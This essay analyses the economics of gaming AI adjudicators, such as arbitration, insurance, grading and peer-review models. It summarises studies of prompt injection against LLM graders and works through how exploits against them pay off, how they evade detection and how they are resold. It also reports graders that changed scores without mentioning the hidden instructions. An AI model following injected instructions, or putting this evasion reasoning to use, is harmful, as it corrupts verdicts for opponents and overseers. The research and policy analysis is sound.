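# Financial Incentives to Find and Exploit Flaws in AI Adjudicators

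## What AI adjudicators decide and what a verdict is worth

An AI adjudicator is an AI model whose verdict decides, or strongly shapes, who gets a grade, a payment, a reinstatement or an award. Teachers, health insurers, online platforms and arbitration bodies have begun to use such models, mainly because they process long files faster and more cheaply than a person. Anyone who stands to gain from a verdict can benefit from knowing what sways the model besides the facts and the rules. The value of that knowledge depends on how much is at stake and how easily someone can reverse the verdict.

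The Osman Health Centre in Quebec housed adults on behalf of the public health authority, Santé Québec, and sought back payment in a dispute over roughly CAD 1,225,000. The authority refused in 2021. The contract allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but the association representing Osman sent one almost three years later. In August 2025 an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose by agreement, dismissed the claim as too late. *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that he cited three court cases, an academic article and an earlier arbitral award that did not exist, and that the one genuine authority he cited did not support his point. The Quebec Superior Court found that he had in effect handed his decision to an AI tool. In 2026 it annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator, according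 to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

Osman may still lose, since the court considered the 90-day clause valid. The court faulted the arbitrator, not the parties. But a seven-figure decision had rested on text from a model, and the fake citations revealed this.

Many AI adjudicators are LLM judges. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and an LLM judge is one used to score, compare or decide on material. The same model is an adjudicator when it marks an entrance exam but not when it ranks chatbot answers for a research paper. A quirk is a judge's regular tendency to respond to something other than the merits of the case, such as marking longer answers higher. An exploit is a repeatable way of using a quirk to get a better verdict than the merits warrant. Prompt injection is text in a submission that the model treats as an instruction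 instead of as material to judge. It is possible because an LLM receives its operator's instructions and the submission as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

### One verdict, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that administers private disputes, publishes unusually full rules for its AI adjudicator, the AI Arbitrator. The AAA announced the tool's launch on 3 November 2025 in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). (The ICDR is the AAA's international division.) At launch, the tool decided two-party construction disputes from documents alone, and only if both parties opted in. *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that excluding live witnesses removes cases that depend on their credibility.

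According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had produced no awards by March 2026 and still covered only construction cases in mid-May. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers it for commercial cases too, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page, which advertises results 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. The AAA was already quoting those figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the tool had opened, so they were originally test results rather than a record of decided cases.

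Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version effective from 18 February 2026, the claimant files a case by sending a brief overview of the dispute, the sum it wants and the arbitration agreement. It also pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent then has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a dispute that already falls under an AAA clause goes to ordinary arbitration. Each party therefore controls whether the model gets the case before arguing anything. This veto offers some protection against a widely known quirk, but none against one that only one side has found. For example, owners would decline the tool if it had a reputation for favouring contractors.

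The parties then file their submissions in turn, with ten business days for each. The claimant files first, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. A counterclaim costs its filer another $2,500 and allows a further reply. Each submission may contain a written argument, evidence, exhibits and legal authority, and the AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what the submissions contain. The parties have by far the most control at this stage, because they write or select everything the model receives about their dispute, and no witness can contradict it.

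The American Arbitration Association (AAA) supplies the rest of the input. It trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, refined it with expert-labelled examples, and steers it with a library of structured legal prompts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). McKinsey, the consultancy whose AI unit helped build the tool, describes using arbitrators' ways of breaking down a claim to create prompts and agents, which are separate model processes that each handle part of the work. The system also retrieves relevant passages from a defined set of documents and adds them to the model's input, according to the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*.

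The model first summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and produces a timeline and a list of issues. The parties can check these and send comments to the human arbitrator. This again gives each party control over some of the input, which is especially useful now that it knows how the model has construed its case. A party's comments may correct a plain mistake or slightly shift the emphasis.

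The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the rule provides for the arbitrator to be removed and for the AI to select another, but it doesn't describe any hearing of the objection. This gives parties a little influence over the reviewer too.

After this, the parties see nothing until the end. The model summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summary. The model then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator comments. Finally, the model drafts an award with brief reasons, damages, and a split of fees and costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due five business days after the feedback stage closes. For ten business days afterwards, a party can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but nothing else.

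The American Arbitration Association says on its product page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", while its rules have both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". These statements are compatible, but they don't establish whether the model in practice decides cases or only advises the arbitrator. That depends on how often arbitrators depart from its draft. The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would want to know, in each case, whether the arbitrator did so. A reviewer who has five days and is paid out of a $2,500 fee probably does not redo the analysis from the exhibits in many cases. However, the arbitrators are specially trained for the job, and a straightforward construction case may not need a new analysis.

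California's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The act, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 574* (2026), prohibits an arbitrator from delegating any part of the decision-making process to a generative AI tool. The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under Reed Smith's interpretation in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), an earlier version would have barred the AI Arbitrator from California-based cases. Whether the final act does so seems to depend on whether a draft that a human may freely rewrite counts as delegation. The Quebec court distinguished the kind of help that researchers and clerical staff give from something that takes over the reasoning and the writing. A model that writes the first full draft is close to that line, although the AAA's parties have consented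 to it and Osman had not.

### What the award is worth once signed

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) described the AI Arbitrator's first cases as low in value, but a verdict can be worth more than the sum in dispute because it may also decide who pays attorney's fees and the arbitration cost. It is also close to final, because a US court can set an award aside only if the arbitrator exceeded his or her powers, misbehaved or showed bias, and generally cannot examine the reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubted that one invented citation would be enough to set an award aside. Osman's route might therefore have been unavailable in the United States.

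Awards in small claims are also harder to challenge in court. In LaPaglia v. Valve, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. Bloomberg Government reported that a federal court dismissed the petition without ruling on the accusation, because the case raised no federal question and fell short of the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states. The losing party can still go to state court, but with $40,000 at stake it will hesitate to pay for a challenge it is very unlikely to win. Parties can avoid some of these problems by agreeing at the outset that the award will be advisory, but a favourable verdict is then worth much less to the winner.

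### Insurance, grades and suspended accounts

Models handle more money in health insurance than in any other field. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of large health insurers in 16 US states. It found that 84% used AI for some operational purpose, 44% for adjudicating claims, and 37% for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before treating a patient. The tools include both LLMs and predictive models. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial, so formally the model may approve a request but can only advise on denying it.

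Mello and colleagues are sceptical of that review. A reviewer who starts from an AI summary may already have a notion of the "right" answer, and there are worries that insurers press reviewers to follow the recommendation. They propose that a professional assess complex requests without an AI-made summary of the file. The AAA's design seems to fall short of that standard, since its arbitrator works with the model's summaries, analysis and draft, though it does let both sides check the summaries first. The AAA also has no stake in who wins, whereas an insurer runs the model that rules on its own bills.

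A patient has the price of a treatment at stake, or the treatment itself, while a hospital has that price at stake across all its claims. Patients and doctors can appeal, and in one study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public programme for older people, nearly 82% of appeals succeeded at least in part. This is not an error rate for denials in general, because people presumably appeal when they have a good case. But only a small fraction of people appeal, so most wrong denials probably stand.

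In grading, a mark seldom has a set monetary value, although a university place, a scholarship or a professional licence may depend on it. If a teacher uses a model for first marks, the model's mark is advisory and the student takes a complaint to the teacher. In a large standardised test, a model can decide the mark, with no person reading the script unless somebody asks for a re-mark.

Online platforms use models to remove posts and suspend accounts in volumes that no staff could handle. A user may lose a single comment or, if they sell through the platform, their entire income. Users appeal to the platform first, and a model may sort or judge the appeal too. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 bars all but small platforms from deciding these appeals by automated means alone. Under the same law, a user who loses can go to a certified outside body, but its decision does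 not bind the platform. Some proposals for settling betting contracts go further and would pay out based on a model's answer without human review.

### Improving a case, presenting it, and deceiving the model

Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra concrete work. It improves its case if it searches its files, finds the signed change order that authorised the work, and adds it to the submission. It improves its presentation if it already has the change order and moves it to the front, arranges its brief in the order in which the model lists issues, and borrows the vocabulary of past awards. It engages in deception if it backdates a change order, cites a case that does not exist, or hides an instruction to the model in an exhibit. Such a hidden instruction, known as a prompt injection, is deceptive even if it contains no false statement about the concrete work, because it disguises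 a command as evidence.

One rough test is to imagine a careful human reader who has unlimited time and knows how the file was put together. Finding the change order would alter her verdict, the rearranged brief would not, and the forgery would count against the party that sent it. Few people defend deception, and the American Arbitration Association's rules require parties to behave honestly. If a party doesn't, the AAA may decline to administer the case or the party's related cases. The disagreement is about where to draw the line between cases like the change order and cases like the rearranged brief.

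Lawyers have always written for their judge, and nobody calls a clear brief cheating. Better presentation can also correct an error. If the model overlooks a valid argument on page 40, moving it to page 1 gets the party the verdict it deserved, so this is not an exploit under the definition above. In insurance, the distinction between a stronger case and a better-presented one nearly disappears, because part of what the insurer assesses is the paperwork. Mello and colleagues count it as a benefit that AI can help hospitals avoid denials caused by "poorly explained information". A better explanation of medical necessity fits both descriptions.

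If an AI adjudicator can decide the same facts differently depending on how they are worded, the respondent may lose money because of wording it never agreed to be judged on, and the party with more time or better software to test wordings will win more often. Rules that confine the decision to the submissions make this harder to detect, because there is no outside record to compare the result with.

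A party can use the same AAA product to improve its case or to improve only its presentation. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit its side of a construction dispute and receive a simulated decision based on the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. The AAA recommends the tool for developing legal strategy and deciding whether to settle. If a subcontractor learns from a simulated loss that it lacks proof of delivery, and then finds that proof, it has improved its case. If it instead submits the same facts in six versions and files the one that gets the best simulated decision, it has improved only the presentation. The simulator works from one side's papers, so that version might fail once the other side replies.

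A sensible way to draw the line is to ask whether the adjudicator could openly give the feature as a reason. It could justify a written award by saying that the change order was easy to find and authorises the work, but not by saying that the brief was longer. However, a model's stated reasons may omit what influenced its decision, and in the AAA's process the losing party never sees the draft or the analysis behind it.

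## When looking for a flaw pays

Finding out what sways an AI adjudicator takes time and money, and a party will normally spend them only if it expects to get more back. Suppose a party already has an exploit that works. Its average gain each time it uses the exploit, g, is:

g = (rise in the chance of winning × value of the verdict) − (chance of detection × penalty) − cost per use

If g is above zero, using the exploit pays. Finding it is a separate expense, the discovery cost, which the party pays once no matter how many cases it goes on to file. Searching therefore pays when:

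g × number of cases > discovery cost

Suppose a clinic bills an insurer $2,000 for a procedure, and wording the claim a certain way raises the chance that the insurer's model approves it by 5 percentage points. The wording is then worth $100 per claim on average. The insurer has a 1% chance of noticing and imposing a $3,000 penalty, which costs the clinic $30 on average, and each use takes $5 of staff time. The net gain per claim is therefore g = $65. If finding the wording cost $50,000, the clinic breaks even at 770 claims.

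Winning the initial verdict is worth less than the invoiced amount to a party with a good chance on appeal. If the clinic's claim is sound and it would win four appeals out of five, a denial costs it only about $400 on average, plus the trouble of appealing. Five per cent of $400 is $20, which doesn't cover the $35 of expected penalty and staff time. A clinic with a bad claim would lose the appeal too, so it still has the full $2,000 at stake. Appeals therefore discourage exploits mainly among people who deserve to win, and only if they appeal, which few patients do.

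### One claim or ten thousand

A patient with a single $2,000 claim would spend $50,000 to gain $65. With the same odds and costs, a one-time claimant would need a verdict worth about $1 million to cover the search. Osman's claim against Santé Québec was roughly that large, so a one-off dispute can justify a search. An ordinary patient, student or suspended user has no reason to look. A billing company that files 10,000 claims a year would gain $650,000 in the first year from the same $50,000 search.

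This assumes that the company can pay its penalties and keep using the exploit. If the insurer has a 1% chance of noticing each use, it will notice about eight of the first 770. If it repairs the model the first time it notices, the company gets only about 100 uses on average, worth $6,500, and loses money however many claims it has. To recover $50,000, the company would need an exploit that the insurer notices less than once in about 560 uses. A repeat filer should therefore care a great deal about how long an exploit lasts. It would probably avoid hidden instructions, which are hard to explain away, and prefer wording and ordering that look like ordinary good drafting.

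A repeat filer also has more to lose. An insurer that catches one patient can recover one payment, but an insurer that catches a billing company may reopen years of claims. If a single detection put $50,000 at risk instead of $3,000, the expected penalty would be $500 per claim, so exploiting a flaw for a $100 advantage would lose money on average.

People who would never search for a flaw themselves can still buy one. If a seller charges $40 a claim, a one-time claimant keeps $25 of the $65, and the seller recovers its $50,000 after 1,250 sales. The buyer bears the risk of the penalty. Similar trades already exist around other automated decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) notes that firms spend many millions of dollars a year on search engine optimisation (changing their websites to rank higher). A quick search also turned up more than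 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score".

Anyone who buys a method for exploiting a flaw can pass it on for free, which is a problem for the seller. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI models. According to *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), many of these instructions share identical wording, and one author took the idea from a post on X, so finding it took almost no effort. But conferences had started to screen for such text, and one rejected a paper by that author before review. Identical wording is easy to search for, so free copies probably raise the chance of detection for everyone who uses them.

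Someone who finds a flaw but has no cases to file could also report it to the adjudicator, if the bounty is more than they would earn by selling it.

### What a search costs

Most of the $50,000 in the example would go on labour and feedback, because somebody has to think of variations, try them and learn which did better.

Feedback matters because small effects are hard to detect. Suppose an adjudicator approves half of all claims and returns only a yes or a no. To show that a certain wording raises the approval rate by 5 percentage points, a filer needs about 1,600 claims with the wording and 1,600 without it, by the usual statistical standard (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm). A patient files too few claims to do this, but a billing company may do it almost by accident, because its clerks already write claims in different ways and the insurer's payments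 show which ones worked.

A filer looking for a flaw usually learns more per attempt from a numerical score than from a yes or no. Being able to resubmit the same case also helps, because the filer can change only the wording. Unlimited resubmission can be profitable even without an exploit. If a model approves a borderline claim on 30% of runs, three independent attempts give the filer a 66% chance of at least one approval.

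Parties can learn little this way from the AI Arbitrator, since every filing requires a fee and a willing opponent. The Resolution Simulator is a more useful source of feedback because it doesn't require an opponent.

AI agents reduce the labour of looking for a flaw, because they can draft variations, submit them, read the results and adjust with little human time. Model charges may also be tiny. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) compares ways of using a language model to tune software settings. For a run of up to 24 measurements, two simple methods cost 0.02 and 0.03 cents in model charges, and a more elaborate one cost half a cent. Another method needed an expert to answer six to ten short emails beforehand, but its users could then apply the resulting rules to any number of runs. Exploiting a flaw likewise involves one-off work to find it and further work for each use. Claims and legal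 files are longer than software settings, and judging them is a different task, but even at a thousand times the price, the half-cent run would cost $5.

An automated search doesn't need access to the system's internals either. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) describes a search for inputs that make an AI-run network controller perform badly. The search uses only the outcomes of past attempts to choose what to try next, without the program's code or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The standard version of the technique often got stuck on weak inputs, and without constraints it could produce implausible ones. Someone gaming an adjudicator would have similar trouble, since the submission still has to look like a real claim.

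Some exploits may need no access to the adjudicator. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewriting only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of its text, substantially raised AI reviewers' evaluations. The rewriting required no knowledge of the model or its instructions, and it succeeded more than half the time when the AI had first recommended rejection. A human editor might still have rejected those papers. But if similar methods work on other adjudicators, the discovery cost could fall to little more than the cost of rewriting a page.

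In the clinic example, a discovery cost of $500 would lower the break-even point to eight claims. At $50, even a patient with one claim would search. So repeat filers have the largest advantage when searching is expensive, although they would still have better data than anyone else even if searching were cheap.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory before anyone used LLM judges. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects spend money or effort changing their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, who decides, and a Contestant, who wants to be accepted. Its opening example is a school that considers how many books applicants have at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn this can fill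 an attic with unread books.

The Jury moves first and publishes a rule, f, that assigns every input either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant has an input x, sees the rule, and may change x to another input y at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a Contestant whose input would be rejected changes it only if reaching an input that the rule accepts costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on the changed input to match the correct verdict on the original one.

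Since the Jury commits itself first, it can predict how Contestants will respond to each possible rule and pick the one that does best given those responses. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. To put invented numbers on the school example, suppose the school wants families that own at least 100 books, and every family would buy up to 39 more to get a child in. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, it admits families that started with as few as 61. If it sets the cutoff at 139, families with 100 books will buy the extra 39, and families with 99 will give up. The school then sorts families correctly, but many deserving ones have to buy books they don't want. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves for a broad class of costs that when an institution makes its decisions more accurate by guarding against gaming, people who deserve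 a yes have to spend more money or effort to get one.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs work as they do for books, with a change costing the price of the new state minus the value of the old one. For arbitrary costs, they proved that getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

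The Contestant's decision resembles the formula for g. The 2 corresponds to the value of the verdict, and c(x, y) to the cost per use. The game has no penalty, and it has no discovery cost because the Contestant can read the rule.

An LLM judge doesn't fit this model well. Nobody publishes its quirks, so a party has to search for them. The operator may not know them either, in which case it can't adjust its cutoff in advance as the school does. Later models, such as the one in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), are a better guide to the search stage because they allow for people who don't fully understand the rule.

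Keeping the rule secret raises the cost of finding a flaw, but Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy a weak defence because people can often learn a rule by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) add in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that secrecy can create inequality between insiders who know how a system works and everyone else. For an AI adjudicator, the insiders are likely to be repeat filers, who see far more of its decisions than anyone else.

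### When the effort improves something real

Hardt and colleagues treat a Contestant's changes as gaming, but some effort is useful. A student who wants a better mark can cheat or learn the material. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the example of a class with a test and homework to ask when a teacher can make learning the better choice.

In one version of their example, an hour of study adds 2 units to the test score and 2 to the homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score only. Each shortcut raises its one score faster than study does, but matching an hour of study on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the test and homework properly can therefore make study the best use of the student's time. If cheating and copying added 5 units an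 hour instead, they would match an hour of study in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would get the student to spend all the time studying.

Balancing several measures therefore works when a cheat has to fake each one separately, but it won't work well against a hidden instruction that raises every score at once.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formalize the distinction between improvement and gaming. Improvement changes the true quality that the decision-maker cares about, while gaming changes only the prediction of it. In their example, an employer favours programmers who have contributed to open-source software. This rewards improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without getting any better. Miller and colleagues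 prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect.

This definition fits grading better than claims. A student can still learn before the exam, but a subcontractor filing for payment has already either done the authorised work or not, and finding the signed change order doesn't change that. If the adjudicator's target is whether the subcontractor is owed the money, finding the document would oddly count as gaming. Finding it counts as an improvement if the target is whether the subcontractor has proved its claim, which is closer to what an arbitrator confined to the submissions decides.

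The difficulty of honest improvement also matters. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the cutoff choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. Making improvement easier leads more of the people further from the cutoff to improve, and if improvement is too hard, everyone who acts at all manipulates. An insurer that makes it easy to send in a missing record might therefore reduce gaming without detecting any of it.

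Whether a claim is borderline also affects g. An exploit does nothing for a claim that the model would approve or reject anyway, so the 5-point average in the clinic example could come from a gain of 50 points on one claim in ten and none on the rest. A clinic that could recognise the borderline claims would use the exploit only on those, gaining $965 per ten claims instead of $650 and giving the insurer a tenth as many chances to notice. Recognising them takes experience with the adjudicator, which again favours the repeat filer.

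Repetition can also favour honesty. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares a person who never games with one who never improves, over an endless series of evaluations. In simulations with evaluations designed to encourage improvement, never gaming was the best policy. This seems plausible for students, who keep what they learn from one test to the next. A billing company is in nearly the opposite position, because documenting one claim well does little for the next, while the same exploit works on both.

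### Gans's model of manipulated referees

Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, argues that preventing as much manipulation as possible can be a mistake when the AI adjudicator performs poorly. His setting is academic peer review, where authors have papers of high or low quality and can hide a prompt injection in them, with some chance of detection. Referees can put in the effort to read a paper themselves or hand it to an AI with little effort.

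When the AI is a poor judge of papers, referees may still give it every paper because using it takes little effort. Its reviews then don't separate good papers from bad well enough, and the market collapses. With a moderate chance of detection, only authors with low-quality papers find it worth the risk to manipulate the AI with hidden instructions, presumably because a good paper has a fair chance without them. A hidden instruction is then evidence of a bad paper, and referees have a reason to distrust a glowing AI review. They therefore read some papers themselves and leave the rest to the AI, and their reading can keep the market going.

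Catching hidden instructions helps a journal more when good authors don't use them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 papers are bad and the journal catches half of all hidden instructions. If only the bad papers contain them, the journal removes 25 bad papers, and two-thirds of the remaining 75 are good. If all 100 papers contain them, the journal removes 25 good and 25 bad papers on average, and half of the remaining 50 are good, the same share as before.

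Both too little and too much detection spoil the effect. In an earlier abstract in RePEc's *nep-sog New Economics Papers* (2025), Gans found that if detection is too low, all bad papers carry instructions and the market unravels, and that if detection is perfect, referees go back to using only the AI and acceptance collapses.

When the AI is good, tolerating manipulation has no benefit. The AI can sort papers well enough without human help, so there is no gain from scaring referees into reading them, and manipulation only corrupts a useful review. Strong detection is then the best policy. In the earlier abstract, the benefit appeared at intermediate AI quality, but the current one limits it to low quality and recommends strong detection at intermediate quality too. Because the result changed this much between versions, it is a weak basis for tolerating manipulation at any particular level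 of AI quality.

Better AI can make reviews less informative. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models authors who use AI to polish their papers and reviewers who use it to write plausible reports without evaluating anything. In this model, once the AI passes a certain level of capability, reviewers' effort suddenly collapses and editors learn less from the reports. Gans and Hakobyan seem to disagree because Gans focuses on how accurately AI judges papers, while Hakobyan focuses on how easily it lets reviewers appear to have judged them.

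The chance of detection may also depend on what the manipulators do. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies people who write with an LLM and can spend time or effort disguising its use. Each person weighs the quality of the text against the penalty for detection and the effort of writing and disguise. A detector can lead some of them to use the LLM more, because editing out the LLM's telltale habits also removes some of its faults. It can also lead people to produce worse work, for example by giving up help that would have improved the text. In the clinic example, spending another $10 per claim to halve the chance of detection would raise g from $65 to $70, so the clinic would pay for the disguise.

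### Insurers and arbitrators in place of referees

Gans's argument holds only if good authors abstain from using hidden instructions, which is doubtful even in peer review. The author whom the Blog of the APA quoted had not explicitly broken the conference's policies. An author who sees no rule against hidden instructions and expects a careless AI review may use them even in a good paper.

The assumption looks even weaker in insurance. A hospital with a sound claim may fear a wrongful denial, which gives it a reason to use an exploit too. A billing company that has found a helpful wording will probably put it in every claim, because sorting the strong claims from the weak ones would cost more than using it. An insurer that spots the wording therefore learns something about the company but almost nothing about whether the claim is sound. Easy appeals would bring insurance closer to Gans's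 model, because they reduce what an honest claimant gains from an exploit.

An insurer also has different motives from a referee. It loses money when its model wrongly approves a claim and saves money when the model wrongly denies one, so it has its own reason to check approvals. The legal safeguards instead protect against wrongful denials. Where a professional must review denials but not approvals, a human may never see an exploit that wins approval unless the insurer chooses to audit. A rule that catches a little over 3% of uses would make the clinic's exploit unprofitable, but nothing in the insurer's ordinary workflow guarantees that detection rate.

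In arbitration, unlike in peer review, the opposing party receives the submissions and has a financial reason to look for anything improper. In July and August 2026, hidden instructions were found in a US court filing and the plaintiff was sanctioned, according to Search Engine Journal. An opponent is much less likely to notice that a brief's wording merely suits the model.

The human arbitrator who reviews the AI Arbitrator's draft resembles Gans's referee, and a real risk of manipulation might encourage closer reading. However, Gans measures welfare across a whole market, where gains elsewhere can outweigh the harm from a few undeserved acceptances. In arbitration, each successful exploit harms a particular opponent.

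## Hidden instructions and surface features in graded work

Computers have scored essays since the 1960s. The early programs could not follow an argument, so they measured features that tend to accompany good writing, such as connectives, varied vocabulary and long sentences. A test taker could include all of these without writing well. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) cites work on this weakness going back to 2001. It also cites a 2020 study in which strings of meaningless characters misled software that grades students' answers on their content.

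Ravindran and Choi, who work for the testing organisation ETS, tested whether newer software had the same weakness. They trained a small language model on about 15,500 school essays that people had marked from 1 to 6, and its marks agreed closely with those of human markers. Repeating an essay's text once raised its mark by 0.93 points on average, and a second repetition brought the gain to 1.28. Middling essays gained the most. Adding impressive but irrelevant language slightly lowered the mark. Unlike older software, this model did not reward fancy words, but it still rewarded length. A simple check or a quick look by a person would catch a repeated essay.

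That model could only return a number. A general-purpose LLM can follow a marking scheme written in plain language, so the teacher doesn't have to train a model, but it may also follow instructions in the student's essay.

### The Wharton experiment

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the Wharton School tested how often that happens in roughly 40,000 gradings. They used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers picked at random from the top 10,000 on SSRN, an online archive. The graders were three frontier models (the most capable of their time), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, plus the older and cheaper GPT-4o mini. They ran GPT-5.2 both with a little step-by-step reasoning and with none.

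Each model scored papers from 0 to 10, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality. The researchers steered scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for them to rise. The models graded a clean version of every paper and six versions with a hidden request for full marks. The request was either short or long and appeared in one of three positions in the document. Each model graded each version ten times because its marks for the same paper can vary between runs.

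The hidden text raised the frontier models' scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average, or a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter in either setting. But on the long research papers, some versions of the text raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points, while others had no effect. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 points on average. Longer requests raised scores more than short ones on both the strong and the weak models.

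Wanjura and colleagues call the 2.6-point rise negligible for most practical grading. That is fair for Claude and GPT-5.2, but Gemini is weaker than the three-model average suggests, which matters to any student it grades. Small rises can also matter at a grade boundary. This rubric gives only whole points, so an average rise of a quarter of a point could mean that one paper in four gains a full point, enough to pass a student who was one point short.

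The models almost never mentioned the hidden text. They mentioned it in 1.4% of the frontier trials, Claude did in only 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never did. The longer requests also asked the model not to mention them, which may have prevented some remarks.

These figures can go into the formula for g, the average gain from each use of an exploit. Suppose a point out of ten is worth $200 to a student, and a student caught using hidden text must retake the course at a cost of $6,000. Against the average frontier model, the student gains $52, but the expected penalty is $84 if the instructor reads every comment the model writes, so the student loses money on average. GPT-4o mini was the easiest grader to fool and the least likely to report the hidden text. Against it, the student gains nearly $400, and its comments never reveal the hidden text. With any of these models, an instructor who looks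 only at the final score has no deterrent unless something else checks the file.

### A study that found graders "highly vulnerable"

Two months later, *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result. The researchers took 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each, and tried three ways of raising the mark: instructions they wrote by hand, instructions that another model wrote and refined, and misleading examples of marking. Across five LLM graders, 56.9% of attempts raised the mark.

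Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of graders. Two of the five were open models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were cheaper versions of larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the grader most like Wharton's frontier models, and direct instructions, whether written by a person or a model, raised its marks less than 10% of the time. When Claude's own instructions included a warning, such attempts lowered its marks by about 3% of the scale on average, even though no one imposed a penalty.

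Wharton didn't test the misleading examples, which raised Claude's marks in 40% of attempts even with the warning in place. The average increase over all attempts was 12% of the scale. The resistance Wharton found was to simple commands, and it may not extend to text that contains no command.

The two studies also measured success differently. Li, Filippov and colleagues counted any rise in the mark as a success, so if a grader's marks vary from run to run, some of those successes are luck. Wharton's ten runs per version average out most of that variation. But luck can't explain the results for the weakest grader, Llama-3.1-8B. Hand-written instructions raised its marks by an average of 55% of the scale, even after a warning.

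The marking task probably matters too. A wrong answer to a chemistry question can go from no marks to full marks if the manipulation succeeds. Wharton's papers started near the middle of the scale, and a model had to misjudge five criteria to award a perfect score.

The refined instructions came from a cheap automated search, in which a model proposed a wording, received the scores and tried again. They worked less well and less consistently than the ones people wrote by hand. This should slightly raise estimates of the discovery cost. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the feedback, because a score shows that a wording failed but not why. A grader that returns written comments would be more useful to a searcher. The search was also small, with only 20 answers and one grader to practise on.

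### AI reviewers of research papers

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models review 898 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without an invisible instruction. Among the papers that each model had at first scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised GPT-5.4's score on 9.5% and Gemini 3 Flash's on 76%. For Gemini 3 Flash, it lifted 71% of these papers to 8 or more, which the researchers treat as good enough for acceptance.

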